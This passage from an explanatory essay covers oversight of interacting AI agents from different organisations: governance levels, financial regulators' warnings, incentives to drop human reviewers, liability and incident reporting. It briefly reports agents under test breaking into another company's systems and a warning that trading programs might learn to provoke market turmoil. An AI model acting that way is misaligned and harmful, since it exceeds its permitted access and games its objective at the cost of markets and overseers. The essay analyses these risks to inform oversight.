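Who can prevent such a failure depends on which rules the companies share. Reid and colleagues distinguish three levels of governance by the minimum set of rules that binds any two agents. Their framework concerns agents built on language models, but the question of who can see and stop the whole system also applies to simpler programs.

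| Level | Who can see the whole | Who can stop it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation governs every agent | That organisation, if it brings together what its teams know | The same organisation | The shop's pricing and ordering programs |
| Several organisations accept common rules | The platform operator, within its own platform | The operator can stop everyone; each member can stop only its own agents | An exchange that pauses trading |
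| No common authority | Usually nobody | Each organisation can stop its own agents and block others | Agents that deal with strangers on the open internet |

At the first level, the organisation has the legal power to do everything necessary but might not use it. OpenAI had that power over its own tests but didn't use it in time. Once its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI could still stop them but could not see or repair all the damage there.

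At the second level, an operator can see patterns that its members can't. In the case of the $23 million book, both sellers traded on Amazon. Each could see the other's posted price, while Amazon could presumably have seen the whole exchange and paused both listings. But an operator can see only what happens on its own platform. In the flash crash, the futures exchange could halt its own market, but arbitrage programs had already spread the fall to share trading.

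Reid and colleagues point out that members of a platform with common rules still have different incentives and know little about one another's agents. A seller has no reason to tell a competitor that its pricing agent is faulty, so the platform may have to require members to report faults or keep a shared log.

At the third level, an organisation should distrust unfamiliar agents by default. It can verify the other agent's claims, restrict what its own agent may do, or refuse to deal with the other agent. Organisations can also agree on voluntary standards and build common systems for identifying agents, but nobody can force others to join.

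A company's level depends on where it decides to use its agents, and that level can change quickly. If the shop lets its purchasing agent look for new suppliers on the open internet, the shop moves from the first level to the third, but its lawyers may still be relying on controls that work only inside the company.

According to Reid and colleagues, interactions between different organisations' agents make it harder to find out whose action caused a result, check that every agent has permission to act, follow what the agents are doing, and test whether the whole system is fit for use. Fear of dismissal or a lawsuit may restrain an employee, but it doesn't restrain a program. They therefore want an identifiable person or organisation to answer for each agent. This would help investigators know whom to ask, but it would not settle how to divide the blame when 20 agents each contributed a little.

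### What financial supervisors have said

Regulators supervised the financial system as a whole long before AI agents existed. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the stability of the UK's financial system, published an assessment of AI. It warned that programs at different firms could take similar positions and react in the same way in a crisis, which would make price swings worse. A weakness in a widely used model could also lead many firms to misjudge the same risk and lend too much to the same kind of borrower.

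The committee also warned that a trading program might learn that it makes more money when markets are in turmoil, and then act in ways that make turmoil more likely, without anyone instructing it to. This could happen even if firms used different models. The committee did not claim that AI had already caused such a crisis.

The danger may still have been limited at the time. In a November 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, firms classed only 2% of their uses of AI as fully autonomous. But more than half of the uses involved some automated decision-making, and a person who formally approves a program's trades may have too little time to change them.

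In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together financial authorities from the world's largest economies, found that most authorities were at an early stage in monitoring how firms use AI. They lacked common definitions and comparable data, and struggled to judge which AI services a firm could not do without. The FSB was particularly concerned about firms' dependence on a small number of suppliers.

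To assess whether banks' AI programs will fail together, a supervisor could send the same 1,000 invented loan applications to 50 banks and check whether their programs misjudge the same ones. The supervisor would learn little about this from counting how many banks use AI.

Since January 2025, rules in both the EU and the UK have also allowed financial supervisors to oversee technology suppliers that the authorities designate as critical to the financial sector. They can therefore deal with a fault at a supplier without waiting for hundreds of banks to discover it separately. This oversight doesn't cover feedback loops between programs that different firms built themselves.

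### Whether competition removes the people

Even if every company understood these dangers, each might still remove its reviewers to keep up with competitors. Mckernon and Shovelain's "races to the bottom" are an example of this problem.

Suppose ten companies' programs affect one another, and each company spends $300,000 a year on reviewers. If one company removes its reviewers, more errors spread, and each of the ten loses an average of $100,000 a year. The company that removed its reviewers still gains $200,000 a year, while the other nine lose $900,000 between them.

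The same reasoning applies to every company, whatever the others do. If all ten remove their reviewers, each saves $300,000 but loses ten times $100,000, and ends up $700,000 worse off than if all had kept them. In general, if s is what a company saves, d is the loss that its decision causes to each company, and N is the number of companies, the problem arises when

d < s < N × d.

If s is smaller than d, each company keeps its reviewers out of self-interest. If s is larger than N × d, the reviewers cost more than they are worth to the whole group, provided the companies bear all the losses. If customers or the public bear some of the losses, the group would also remove reviewers who are worth keeping.

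The calculation assumes that the reviewers prevent errors. If they approve everything, companies that drop them to compete save money and remove very little protection. Speed can add to the pressure to drop them, since a company that waits an hour for approval may lose a sale to one that answers at once.

There is some evidence that companies don't always give in to this pressure. Reid and colleagues consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups. By mid-2026, organisations whose agents dealt with customers were limiting them to narrow tasks with strict controls, because they feared for their reputation or had to satisfy regulators. Even most of the start-ups the researchers knew of sold tightly limited agents. These were a small selection of firms in a young market, so their caution may not last. Consumers who run their own agents face no such internal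 checks, and those agents have begun to use companies' services.

**Liability** is the most direct reply to the problem, since it makes a company pay for the harm it does to others. In the example, a company that removed its reviewers would then face a loss of up to $1 million for a saving of $300,000. But the victims have to prove who caused their loss. If they succeed in a share q of cases, the company's expected cost is

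$100,000 + q × $900,000.

This exceeds the $300,000 saving only if q is above about 22%. Proof may well be rarer than that when an error has passed through five companies' programs, so liability depends on shared logs that show where the error began.

The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and can make claims easier to prove. In some technically complex cases, courts may presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm. But the rules compensate individuals for harm such as injury and damaged property, so the shop could not use them to recover the money it lost in a price loop.

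Liability rules can also give organisations bad incentives about human review. Crootof and colleagues list these rules among both the laws that encourage organisations to keep a person in the loop and those that discourage it. For example, if courts blame a company more readily when an employee overrides a program than when she follows it, the company has a reason to forbid overrides. If a reviewer's approval shifts the blame to her, the company has a reason to keep her even if she finds no errors.

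A common standard can help because no company loses business by following a rule that its competitors also follow. It needs enforcement because, in the example, a company still gains $200,000 by secretly breaking the rule. If inspectors catch one offender in four, the fine must exceed $800,000 to remove that gain. The standard should also specify a result, such as a tested catch rate or a working automatic stop, because a rule that only requires a certain number of reviewers would preserve jobs without preventing errors.

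Companies can also share incident reports. Suppose each company believes that it would lose only $50,000 a year by removing its reviewers, but shared reports show that the true figure is $350,000. Each would then keep its reviewers out of self-interest. If the true figure were $100,000, each would still have an incentive to remove them. Even then, the reports can help companies connect events that look unrelated. Hugging Face knew that somebody had broken into its systems and OpenAI knew that its agents had misbehaved, but it took days for anyone to link the two.

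Companies have good reasons to keep quiet about their failures, so a reporting system has to protect those who use it. American aviation has had such a system since 1976. Pilots and controllers send confidential reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. A similar system for automated decisions would need to limit that protection, or a company could escape liability for a serious failure by reporting it first.

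A supervisor with data from many firms could notice a failure that no single firm can see. Collecting that data takes time. After the flash crash, the SEC decided in 2012 to require a single record of orders and trades across American share markets, but firms did not begin reporting to it until 2020. Such a record also puts sensitive information in one place, where a single break-in could expose it.

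In most industries, no supervisor routinely collects records of what every company's programs do. For online shops, this would mean collecting the prices that every shop's program sets each minute, which would be excessive for goods such as coats. A more modest rule would require platforms to keep their logs for a fixed period and give an investigator access when losses pass a certain amount. The investigator could then find out how the failure spread, but stopping it in time would still depend on the limits each shop and platform had set beforehand.
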